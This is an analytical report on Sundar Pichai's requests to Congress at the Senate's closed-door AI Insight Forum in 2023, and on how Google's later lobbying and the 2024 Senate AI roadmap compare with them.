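# Sundar Pichai at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, September 2023, and Google's later federal lobbying

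## The forum and what Pichai had said about AI regulation before it

On 13 September 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and of its parent company Alphabet, spoke at a private meeting in the US Senate about what Congress should do on artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate's majority at the time, hosted it. This was the first AI Insight Forum, one of nine closed meetings on AI that Schumer and three other senators held between September and December of that year. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke too, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates.

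Schumer closed the forum to the press and the public. Outsiders have only a press summary of the prepared remarks Pichai gave to reporters, which included four suggestions for Congress, and a brief comment he made outside. The prepared remarks may differ from what he said in the room. This is weak evidence of what Google wanted from the federal government, so the meeting's format and what Pichai had been telling governments since 2019 are useful context.

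### Why Schumer did not rely on hearings

Congressional committees usually take evidence in public hearings, where witnesses read opening statements and each member then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects. In a June 2023 speech at a Washington think tank (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*), Schumer argued that this process was too slow for AI, which would have turned into something new by the time Congress acted. He also thought senators knew too little about AI to run the usual process well. They had very little legislative history to draw on, unlike with labour, health care or defence, and even experts weren't sure which questions to ask.

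Schumer's alternative was to have developers, executives, scientists, union leaders and sceptics argue with each other around one table while senators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. In a letter to colleagues quoted by Fortune (2023), he described the forums as "supercharging" the Senate's normal process. In his June speech, he also called innovation the "north star" of any AI law, ahead of security, accountability and the rest of his framework. A chief executive who came to talk about supporting innovation was therefore addressing Schumer's own first priority.

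Schumer organised the forums with two Republican senators, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. As the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (the Senate AI Working Group from here on), the four later explained that they had also worked outside the committees because AI did not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. They had already held three briefings for senators that summer, one of them classified.

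VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* pointed out that Schumer had not said in his June speech that the first forum would be closed to reporters and the public.

### How the day ran

The senators planned two three-hour sessions with lunch in between, according to Seddiq's preview, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Schumer was to moderate the morning and Rounds the afternoon. Each participant got three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Twenty-two speakers at three minutes each take a little over an hour, which left less than two hours of the morning for discussion. Pichai can't have gone into much detail in his opening statement.

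Axios, which had obtained a copy of the schedule, reported in *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) that senators other than the four hosts could attend but could not make remarks or question the speakers. This matters for the record because at a hearing, somebody would probably have asked Pichai which rules Google would accept and which it would fight. The attendees who described the forum discussion to Jalonick and O'Brien recounted points from Musk, Zuckerberg, Gates, IBM's Arvind Krishna and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, but none from Pichai.

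Some of the executives left at lunch. Altman was among those who stayed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. The afternoon group discussed transparency, AI in health care, worker displacement, deepfakes, the coming election and who should regulate AI. Schumer had also left detailed discussion of licensing for the afternoon. Licensing would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. The CNBC report does not list Pichai among those who stayed.

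Counts of who attended differ. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), a report from NPR, gave the number of experts as 22, as did most of the press, but the Senate AI Working Group's own list for the day has 31 names. Each of the nine extra people comes from an organisation that already had someone at the table. Meta had Nick Clegg as well as Zuckerberg, Microsoft had Brad Smith as well as Satya Nadella, and Google had Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, as well as Pichai. Seddiq had reported beforehand that deputies would fill in for some executives after lunch, and Axios had reported that Schumer was asking for high-ranking deputies. The press probably counted only principals, while the Senate counted both principals and deputies. If so, Walker may well have spoken for Google in the session where licensing was on the agenda, though this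 is an inference because the list does not divide the names by session.

The attendance figures for senators are less exact. All 100 were invited. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that over 60 came, while Gabby Miller of the news site Tech Policy Press put the number above 65 in a running log of the forums, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Neither figure shows how long anyone stayed.

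### The show of hands

In the most widely reported moment of the day, Schumer, by his account, asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every person raised a hand. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, described the same scene to reporters. Pichai presumably raised his hand too.

Raising his hand committed Pichai to almost nothing. The question did not specify a regulator, a kind of rule, a class of AI system or a date. Someone who wanted a new federal agency could answer yes, and so could someone who wanted existing agencies to apply existing law and otherwise leave the industry alone. Those in the room included Krishna, who opposed licensing, and Microsoft, which had endorsed it. There was also some social pressure, since few executives would want to be the only person with a hand down in front of sixty senators. Jalonick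 and O'Brien wrote that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation, which seems about right, and Miller noted that nobody proposed or promised even voluntary commitments. Schumer concluded from the show of hands only that Congress had to try to act.

The show of hands is even weaker evidence about Google, because Pichai had said in print more than three years earlier that AI needed regulation.

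### Objections to the closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, objected before the forum and again during it. She told the Washington Examiner, for its article *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that would protect their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. On the day of the forum, she complained that senators had to sit without asking questions, and Miller quoted her as calling closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

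Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would not attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". The day before, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a rival approach, with a new oversight body and licences for high-risk AI. Hawley objected to more than the forum's closed doors. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, quoted him saying that "the whole framework is wrong", by which he meant treating the largest companies' advice as a breakthrough at all.

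Outside groups focused on the guest list. Miller estimated that about 60 per cent of the speakers were public figures from high-profile technology companies. Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the guests' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the wider public. The advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations that speak for Black, brown, disabled and queer people. Some guests also had doubts. Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, warned beforehand that the list might not be the most representative. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic present, had predicted in an August post that many of the chief executives would act as "talking heads" for their policy and communications teams. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI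 Regulation* reproduced the post. The Senate's list gives her prediction some support, since Walker, Clegg and Smith all attended.

Raji spoke more favourably of the forum afterwards, telling the Associated Press that the organisers had taken care to make the conversation as balanced as it could be, and that it was unclear whom the senators would listen to. In a letter to Congress dated 17 October 2023 and published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2023), a group of organisations welcomed the inclusion of some civil society representatives in the first forum and asked legislators to work closely with such groups. More than 85 organisations signed the letter, according to Access Now, one of the signatories.

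Schumer answered the complaints about both the guest list and the secrecy. *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, published by his office, describes a "very balanced group" with sceptics from labour, civil rights and the industry itself. He said that a closed room allowed an open discussion without the time limits and format of a public hearing, and he compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded American semiconductor manufacturing. Rounds was blunter, telling Fox News that the companies might speak "a little more freely" (*Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*). Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, told Communications Daily (2023) that he generally preferred open meetings but thought this one "not a bad step".

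The candour argument has some merit, since people do say different things when no camera is running. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected little, said she had learned a lot. But executives shared their prepared remarks with reporters, so the closed doors hid the part where speakers answered questions and each other, which Schumer had advertised as the reason for the format. Schumer also said that some later forums would be open. When the last two ended in December, Miller was still describing the whole series as private. The Senate's appendix links to written statements from speakers at the second forum but has none for the first.

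### Pichai on regulation, 2019 to May 2023

In an interview with the *Financial Times* in Helsinki in September 2019, when he ran Google but not yet Alphabet, Pichai asked for "smart regulation" that would protect citizens without holding back research. He said governments should look first at their existing laws "rather than assuming that everything you have to do is new" (PYMNTS, *Google CEO Warns Against Aggressive AI Regulation*). Where new rules were necessary, he wanted them to apply to particular industries, such as health care or energy, and he criticised some politicians' idea of vetting all algorithms. On bias, safety and explainability, he thought research had to come before rules (Biometric Update, *Google CEO suggests little new regulation needed for AI*). Business Insider noted that Google had a commercial interest in this position, because AI was central to the growth of its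 advertising and cloud businesses and of its research arm DeepMind, and broad limits on AI would have cost the company a good deal.

Four months later, in January 2020, Pichai, who had just taken charge of Alphabet as well, published an article in the same newspaper with the opposite headline. He wrote that there was "no question in my mind that artificial intelligence needs to be regulated" and that companies could not just build a technology and let the market decide its uses. The substance of his position had changed much less than the headline. 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020), which quoted the article at length, shows that he still started from existing law. He called European privacy rules a "strong foundation" and considered existing medical frameworks good starting points for products such as AI-assisted heart monitors. He asked for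 regulation in proportion to the risk, weighed against the social benefits. Self-driving cars were the only case where he plainly said that governments should write new rules.

Pichai repeated the argument that week in a speech in Brussels, weeks before the European Union was due to publish its plans for AI legislation. Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, reported that an early draft contemplated binding requirements in high-risk sectors such as health care and transport. Pichai's examples came from those two sectors, and Alphabet had businesses in both. He also called it "critical" for the United States and Europe to align their approaches. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) interpreted this as a wish to avoid a patchwork of laws around the world. This suggests that by January 2020 Google expected rules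 and wanted to influence them, though it doesn't make the call for regulation insincere.

In March 2023, an open letter signed by Musk and others called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Pichai would not commit to a pause. When the podcast *Hard Fork* asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to pause, he replied that this would mean little if others carried on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). In the same interview, he compared AI to climate change, saying that it affects everyone, so no one can get safety "unilaterally", and that he hoped the collective will to deal with it would come over time (also quoted in Fortune, 2023).

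This is a reasonable argument against Google pausing alone. A laboratory that stops while its rivals continue falls behind and may not make anyone safer. But the letter had already called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not quickly agree on a pause. Pichai's objection does not count against that proposal and, if anything, supports it. He did not address the proposal. He said that the letter was probably meant to start a conversation, that the matter needed more thought, and that AI was too important not to regulate and also too important not to regulate well.

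He used that last formula again in May 2023, writing in another *Financial Times* article that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". He wanted rules that balanced innovation against potential harms, a discussion that included governments, experts, academics and the public, and cooperation between the United States and Europe. On the same day, Altman and other OpenAI leaders published their own proposal, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments* (Prakash, 2023) reported the two as a single message. Altman was more specific. He suggested an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear power, that could inspect advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. One can disagree with that proposal, or doubt that Altman expected it to be adopted, but Pichai's formula is much harder to disagree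 with because it doesn't define regulating AI "well", which is what the whole dispute is about.

Jalonick and O'Brien reported that outside the forum in September, Pichai declined to give specifics and said that government had a part to play in innovation as well as in "building the right safeguards".

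## What Pichai asked Congress for, and how other executives differed

The fullest account of what Pichai asked for is a three-sentence summary in a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. CNBC had obtained his prepared remarks and summarised them as four areas where Congress could play an important role. Congress could support innovation, through research spending or immigration laws that attract talented workers. It could also drive "greater use of AI in government", apply AI to big problems such as detecting cancer, and advance "a workforce transition agenda that benefits everyone". CNBC quoted only the items on government use and the workforce, and paraphrased the rest.

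Kang's *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge ‘Getting This Right’ With A.I.* (2023), in the New York Times, mentions that Pichai highlighted AI's potential to solve health and energy problems. CNBC's summary doesn't include energy, so either CNBC left it out or Pichai raised it at the meeting. Janet Murguía, a civil rights leader who attended, told Wired that Pichai and others wanted the United States to lead on AI rules. That doesn't distinguish him much from the other guests, since Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, told Kang there was "striking unanimity that America be the leader on AI".

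Nobody, including the Senate, appears to have published the full text of Pichai's remarks at the forum. Meta posted Zuckerberg's remarks on its website, and Google posts transcripts of other Pichai speeches, including the one he gave at a 2025 AI summit in Paris (Pichai (2025), in *The AI Action Summit*). Reporters had the forum remarks on the day, so there is no reason to suspect concealment. Google may have thought that three minutes of talking points weren't worth posting.

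### The four requests

The request for research money and immigration changes is the most concrete, because Congress controls both. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised larger research budgets in 2022, but Congress still has to approve the money each year. To change immigration, Congress would have had to raise the caps on green cards or on H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers. For most private employers, new H-1B visas are limited to a total of 85,000 a year. CNBC's summary doesn't include an amount of money or a type of visa. Schumer said afterwards that one participant had asked for $32 billion, but he didn't name the person, and there is no good reason to assume it was Pichai. Schumer's list of the topics discussed, in FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*, includes immigration.

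Google would have gained from both changes because it hires many engineers from abroad and relies on university research and graduates. But its competitors, start-ups and universities do too, so this request probably had the broadest benefits of the four.

When Pichai asked for greater use of AI in government, he was asking a very large customer to buy more of what Google sells, because federal agencies buy its cloud computing and AI software. Congress could have given agencies money for such software, ordered them to adopt it, or loosened the rules on procurement, the process by which the government buys goods and services. Some of this was already under way. A Senate committee held a hearing on AI and procurement that same week, as Miller noted, and its chairman, Gary Peters, told Axios that several of his bills on the government's own use of AI had already passed. The request could also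 benefit the public, since agencies that use AI might provide better services, and officials who have worked with it might regulate it better.

It is unclear whether "government" included the armed forces. In 2018 Google said it would not renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, citing a conflict with its principles, according to Axios' *Google CEO calls for balanced regulations on artificial intelligence* (2020). Karp was more direct, telling Kang he had delivered his message that the government should support AI in defence, where Palantir has its main customers.

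The cancer request is the vaguest because hospitals and companies, not Congress, apply AI to medical scans. Congress could fund clinical trials, open federal health data to researchers, change how regulators review medical software, or have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pay for AI screening. The value to Google, which had worked on AI for reading mammograms, would have varied widely. A grant to a university hospital would have done little for Google directly, while Medicare payment could have created a market for such tools. Schumer recalled that one speaker "talked about curing cancer", and he told reporters that chief executives wanted government funding for such work. If that speaker was Pichai, he was probably asking for research money, but this is a guess.

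Cancer detection is also one of the most appealing uses of AI. Google took a similar approach at another forum seven weeks later. *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023) opens with the company's projects on "major societal issues", starting with flood forecasts.

The phrase "a workforce transition agenda that benefits everyone" leaves open how much say workers would have, a question that divides employers from unions. Schumer told reporters that the group had discussed both training people for new AI jobs and what to do about workers who lose their jobs or end up with worse ones. Congress could fund training through colleges and apprenticeships, and it could extend unemployment benefits. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, wanted more than training and benefits. In a statement before the meeting, which Michigan Public quoted, she said AI would increase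 prosperity only if workers were at the centre of its creation and of the rules governing it, and she asked for unions to be included as "full partners". That could mean giving workers a say over whether and how an employer introduces AI.

Pichai's record suggests he mostly meant job training. In 2017 he announced in Pittsburgh that Google would give $1 billion over five years to nonprofits that teach job skills (Roberts, 2017, *Google Promises Change to U.S. Workforce With $1 Billion Pledge*). The workforce bills that Google later endorsed dealt largely with training and with measuring AI's effect on jobs. Publicly funded training would have spread the cost of a disruption that Google's products contribute to, without restricting those products. Google deserves some credit, though, for spending its own money on the problem before asking Congress to.

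### Whether he asked for rules, and whether he called them "balanced"

Three of Pichai's four requests, those on research, government use and cancer, would have had the government promote AI, and the workforce request would have softened its effects. None would have obliged Google to do anything. In his opening remarks, Schumer distinguished "transformative" innovation, such as new cures, from "sustainable" innovation, by which he meant safeguards and the tools and laws to enforce them. He said the government had to require these safeguards. Pichai's requests to promote AI belong with the first kind. Only the workforce request comes near the second, because Schumer counted job losses among the harms to be minimised.

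CNBC's summary includes no rule proposed by Pichai, but it could easily have left one out. The same article summarised Zuckerberg's remarks and omitted two similar points that appear in the public full text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023). He said that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards" and that the government was ultimately responsible for balancing the interests involved.

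Pichai most likely said something general in favour of safeguards and proposed no particular rule, though only the text of his remarks could settle it. CNBC would have been less likely to leave out a specific proposal, such as a licence or a compulsory audit, since reporters spent the day trying to find out which rules the companies would accept. His refusal to give specifics outside the room also suggests this. An attendee told the Associated Press, in an early version of its story that Fortune published, that there seemed to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, but did not say who supported it or whether the assessments would be compulsory.

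None of the accounts of the forum by CNBC, the Associated Press, the New York Times or The Verge attributes the word "balanced" to Pichai, though people often say he called for "balanced" regulation there. The description probably comes from The Verge's headline, *Tech leaders want ‘balanced’ AI regulation in private Senate meeting*. The article applies the idea to technology leaders as a group and quotes Zuckerberg at length, but mentions Pichai only as one of the people Schumer invited. The closest quote from Pichai that day is his comment outside the forum about innovation and safeguards.

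"Balanced" is a fair summary of Pichai's general view, but it is weak evidence of what he said at the forum. Axios used "balanced regulations" in a January 2020 headline about him, while noting that he offered no specific proposals, and he asked for balance again in a May 2023 article. Senators would also have learned little from a request for balance, because Schumer had already called balance one of the day's "watchwords" in his opening remarks. Afterwards, Schumer reported a consensus that Congress had to find a way to balance benefits and harms.

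### How the other executives differed

The full text of Zuckerberg's remarks is public, but the accounts of what Gates and Schmidt said come from other people's memories.

| Speaker | Emphasis that day | Regulator or binding rule | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, Google | Research, immigration, government use, health, workforce | None reported | Press summary, comment outside |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and X | Danger to civilisation | A "referee", perhaps a federal AI department | Comments to reporters |
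| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Government should lead | None reported that day | One line of prepared remarks |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Safety, access, open models | None | Full prepared remarks |
| Arvind Krishna, IBM | Regulate risk, not algorithms | Accountability for developers and deployers; no licensing | IBM's preview, an attendee |
| Bill Gates, formerly Microsoft | Hunger; security risks of open models | None reported | Schumer, attendees |
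| Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | Existential risk | None reported | Attendees |

Musk seems furthest from Pichai, though some reports made him sound firmer than he was. The headline on CNBC's story, as carried by Newsio, is fairly categorical (*Elon Musk calls for federal department of AI after Capitol Hill summit*, 2023). According to the technology site OODA Loop, his words were "perhaps a Department of AI", and he thought an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or the Securities and Exchange Commission could come in the following years. He was partly predicting an agency and partly recommending one, and he didn't want it to start by writing rules. He told reporters that events would not begin with "jumping in at the deep end and making rules", according to The Washington Times (2023).

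Even so, he named an institution, and there is no report that Pichai did. Attendees argued over whether to create a new agency or use existing ones. Pichai had earlier preferred existing law and industry-specific rules, which suggests he would have favoured existing agencies, but there is no report that he said so that day.

Altman's statement at the forum was as general as anything Pichai said: "We need government to lead, and we look forward to partnering with you" (Washington Post, quoted in Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*). But in May, Altman had told a Senate hearing that he wanted a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, tests of dangerous models before release, and independent audits (Axios' *AI leaders* (2023)). Senators who heard him in September therefore already had a specific proposal from him to consider, but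 nothing comparable from Pichai.

The companies disagreed about licensing. The day before the forum, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that he agreed in principle with the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, including licences (GeekWire). Krishna planned to tell the forum that licensing "would inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents and limit competition", according to the preview IBM gave to NPR. His reasoning is that a licence costs a start-up about as much in lawyers and paperwork as it costs a giant, which can spread the expense over far more sales. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who did not attend, objected for a different reason, telling Communications Daily (*Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans*, 2023) that an American licence would not bind companies using AI in China or India and could put the United States at a disadvantage. Pichai's position on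 licensing that day is unknown.

Zuckerberg spoke mainly about open models, which a company releases for others to download and modify, as Meta had done with Llama 2. He argued that they spread access beyond a few large firms, that outside scrutiny makes software more secure, and that it was better for the world's standard to be an American open model than a foreign one. He pointed out that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also said that Meta did not release everything and would reconsider open releases if AI came close to superintelligence.

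Gates and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, replied that open models could create security risks, attendees told Kang. Zuckerberg answered in part that cloud providers could add filters to the versions most people would use. Those filters would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to avoid them. His argument that more people can find and fix flaws is stronger for ordinary software, where a patch can remove a flaw, than for a model whose copies Meta can't recall.

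Google had taken the opposite position from Meta on releasing AI models openly. Kang reported that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had said that open release can let outsiders get past safety guardrails and spread misinformation. Attendees told The Japan Times (2023) that Zuckerberg, Altman and Gates expressed differing views on open models, but no one mentioned Pichai taking part in that discussion.

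Gates was closest to Pichai in tone, though his example of a problem AI could help solve was hunger rather than cancer. Schmidt and Musk both raised existential risk. No account of the forum describes Pichai discussing risks on that scale.

### Whether the advice followed the companies' interests

Many senators and reporters noticed how well the executives' advice suited their own companies. Kang, citing Karp as her example, wrote that the executives "took the opportunity to push for their agendas". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the forum to legislators consulting beer distributors about alcohol problems. Hawley told Jalonick and O'Brien that Congress had invited "the biggest monopolists in the world" to give tips on helping them make more money.

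Rubio's accusation was more specific. He said he was not surprised that people who run big companies favoured regulation, because only they could afford to deal with regulators. This is a worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules it is supposed to obey, in this case to keep out smaller competitors. It is a serious argument against the companies that backed licensing, and Krishna made much the same one from inside the industry. It has less force against Pichai, because he is not known to have asked for any rule that could burden a smaller rival. Hawley's complaint fits him better, because Pichai's requests would have brought public money, workers and customers to the industry, and Google was well placed to benefit.

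The best reply is that advice can serve a company and still be good. More research funding or better cancer screening might help the public even if Google profits from it, and senators have to judge the proposals on their merits. The speakers also did not always take the easiest position for their companies. In an interview the following month, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, Krishna acknowledged that the accountability he supported would expose IBM to legal risk, though he thought the risk was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies.

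Schumer defended the forum by saying that people in the room could challenge each other. Warren had predicted to Seddiq that the companies would lobby "without anybody to push back against them", which proved too strong, because Raji, the Berkeley researcher, challenged Musk when he seemed to play down concerns about self-driving cars. Schumer told Axios (2023) that critics had been promised ample time for questions, that the chief executives had answered some very tough ones, and that companies would probably dislike some of the details Congress came up with. Fortune (2023) reported within a week that industry leaders were already warning that regulation would stifle innovation.

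This defence works best where the companies' interests conflict. Meta gains from open models and its rivals have reasons to oppose them, so senators heard both sides from people who knew the technology. The defence works much less well for public research money, government purchases of AI and easier immigration for engineers, because hardly any company there had a commercial reason to object. Any challenge would have had to come from the unions, the civil rights groups or Raji. At the ninth forum, in December, Matthew Biggs, a union president, did object when technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI". He reminded them that the bets would use billions of dollars of taxpayers' money and asked for strict oversight of the spending. No published account of the first forum mentions anyone raising this with Pichai.

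## From the forum to the Senate's roadmap, 2023 to 2024

Google sent speakers to two more of the nine AI Insight Forums, and the Senate published both written statements. Google did not ask for a law in either one. The statements are better evidence of the company's position than a press summary of Pichai's remarks, because they are complete and Google wrote them.

### Google's statements at the later forums

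Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for responsible AI, spoke on 1 November 2023 at the forum on "high impact" uses of AI, such as lending, housing, health care and criminal justice. She listed socially useful projects, including AI screening for breast, colon and lung cancer, but most of her six-page statement described how Google polices itself. She said the company tries to identify harms before it builds a product, has people attack the product before release, and explains to users what they are dealing with. In her example of this testing, testers found that answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, could sound like a person's, so Google restricted its use of "I". Google already paid outside researchers who found security flaws, and it was extending those payments to cover generative AI. A few cloud customers were also trying out its invisible watermark for AI-made images.

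Google did all of this voluntarily. The commitments Doshi cited were also voluntary, made by leading AI companies to the White House that July. She praised the forums and the White House's work in general terms, but did not say whether Congress should require any of these practices. Participants discussed that question that day, and according to the Senate AI Working Group, some suggested testing high-impact systems before deployment for effects on civil rights and public safety. Google already tested its products before launch, so a legal duty to test might have been less of a burden for it than for less careful rivals. But Doshi worked on products, and she may have left policy to colleagues or answered questions about it in the room.

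A week later, Dave Vorhaus, Google's director for global election integrity, took the same approach. In *Written statement of Dave Vorhaus, Google* (2023), he described the watermark, free security keys for political campaigns, and a new company rule that advertisers must disclose digitally altered or generated material in election ads. He did not say whether the law should require such disclosure everywhere. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved a bill that would have required AI disclaimers on political ads.

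### How closely the roadmap matches Pichai's requests

The Working Group published its policy recommendations, the Senate AI roadmap, on 15 May 2024. The roadmap was advice to Senate committees and had no legal force. It addressed each of Pichai's four requests.

Research funding is the closest match. The four senators wanted Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation as soon as possible, using emergency appropriations to close the gap with current spending. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that non-defence agencies had spent about $3 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2023. (The Associated Press described the $32 billion as a three-year total, but the roadmap's figure is annual.) On immigration, the roadmap was about as vague as the summary of Pichai's remarks. It encouraged committees to consider legislation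 to improve the system for highly skilled scientists and engineers, but did not specify a visa or a number.

The roadmap also supported more AI in federal agencies and faster procurement of systems that had met testing standards. The summary of Pichai's request did not include the testing condition.

Several of the roadmap's proposals partly match his cancer request. The senators proposed "AI Grand Challenge" programmes, modelled partly on government and private prize competitions, for work that could transform science, engineering or medicine. They also wanted committees to look at opening biomedical data to machine learning and at how Medicare pays for AI tools. Rounds defended the spending partly by arguing that it could help cure some cancers (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*).

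For workers, the roadmap suggested incentives for retraining, including at community colleges and universities. It also encouraged developers and employers to consult unions as they build and introduce AI. This partly meets what Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO had wanted, though consulting a union falls short of treating it as a "full partner".

The roadmap went well beyond Pichai's known requests on rules. It said that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce existing law and that Congress should, "if necessary", set case-by-case transparency, explainability and testing requirements for high-risk uses. It asked committees to work out when the law should require AI models to be evaluated before release, and whether it should clarify developers' liability for harm. It also raised the possibility of classifying some very powerful systems, much as the government classifies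 nuclear weapons secrets.

The roadmap presented most of these ideas as things to "consider" or "explore". The main exception was a federal data privacy law, which the senators supported outright. The spending section was more specific, with a dollar figure, named agencies and bills ready for a vote.

### Why the match does not show influence

The $32 billion figure predates the forum. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, proposed it in 2021. As Ambrose explained, the commission estimated federal non-defence spending on AI research at $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 and proposed doubling it every year, which brings it to $32 billion after five doublings. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and Andrew Moore, who then ran AI at Google's cloud business, was a member. People with Google ties therefore helped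 produce the figure two years before Pichai spoke. Schmidt also attended the first forum, so he is more likely than Pichai to be the unnamed participant who asked for $32 billion.

Many others wanted the same thing. The Working Group recorded that everyone at the second forum, on innovation, agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended. No Google employee attended, but the participants included the head of the civil rights organisation NAACP, a director from the AFL-CIO, and John Doerr, a venture capitalist on Alphabet's board.

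Three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap had also sponsored a bill that it recommended passing. Heinrich introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, and Young and Rounds were among its co-sponsors. The bill would give researchers access to computing power and data through a National AI Research Resource.

No unusual request from Google is known to have reappeared in the roadmap, and no senator or aide is known to have credited Pichai. Either would be better evidence of influence. It is more plausible that the industry as a whole affected the result, mainly by making binding rules seem less urgent, as the critics argued.

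### The complaint about money without rules

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions from over a dozen organisations in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, and most were critical. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic" and warned that the $32 billion could strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. Google is one of those companies, and it rents out the computing power that researchers with new grants need. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought the senators had produced a roadmap for developing AI but not for regulating it. EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates then released a "shadow report", which argued that the result favoured industry because industry had driven the process.

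Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had attended the innovation forum, including Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, both former White House officials. If the Working Group's account of that forum is right, they had supported the research money. They objected to getting it without the protections. Venkatasubramanian said he felt "betrayed" after taking part in good faith (Lazzaro, 2024, *Senate AI group punts on regulation*).

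The roadmap had defenders too. Arvind Krishna of IBM promised to help carry it out, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that it didn't call for a single federal AI regulator. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, liked the parts on skills and economic measurement but thought the senators had taken "apocalyptic" risks too seriously.

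Schumer replied that AI was "changing too quickly" to regulate easily and that the group hadn't wanted to rush. He also said that the roadmap would "supplement, not supplant" the committees, which were always going to settle the specifics. His first point has some merit, since a rule tied to the size of a model, for example, can go out of date within a year or two. But a duty to tell people when AI helps decide whether they get a job or a flat, which the American Civil Liberties Union wanted, would stay relevant much longer. Lazzaro pointed out that the speed of change did not stop the senators from wanting to spend billions on AI immediately.

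The second point is hard to reconcile with Schumer's original argument for the forums, that the usual committee process was too slow for AI. At the last forum, in December 2023, he was still talking about drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation" (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023’s most pleasant surprise*), but the roadmap contained no such bill.

### Google's own agenda

Google liked the roadmap. The company praised its "strong vision" in a two-page policy paper, Google's *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, which carries no date but must be from after May 2024. The paper has three parts:

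- **Infrastructure and research.** Google asked for public and private investment, passage of the CREATE AI Act, and privacy and copyright rules that let developers use publicly available information.
- **Workforce.** It proposed an "American AI Corps" to modernise training programmes, and "AI clinics", run by community colleges and AI developers, to train people on the job.
- **Adoption.** It wanted small businesses, traditional industries and government to use more AI, with "cloud-first standards" and procurement rules that support it.

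The agenda is close to Pichai's requests and adds some detail. "A workforce transition agenda" means mostly training, as his record had suggested, and Google said its charitable arm was putting $75 million into teaching AI skills to more than a million Americans. The paper pairs government adoption with a preference for cloud computing, which Google sells. It drops immigration and refers instead to building "domestic AI talent". A later web version, Google's *Unlocking AI’s potential in North America*, drops the request about cloud standards and procurement and asks for an "AI Opportunity Strategy" across all levels of government. Google did not explain either change.

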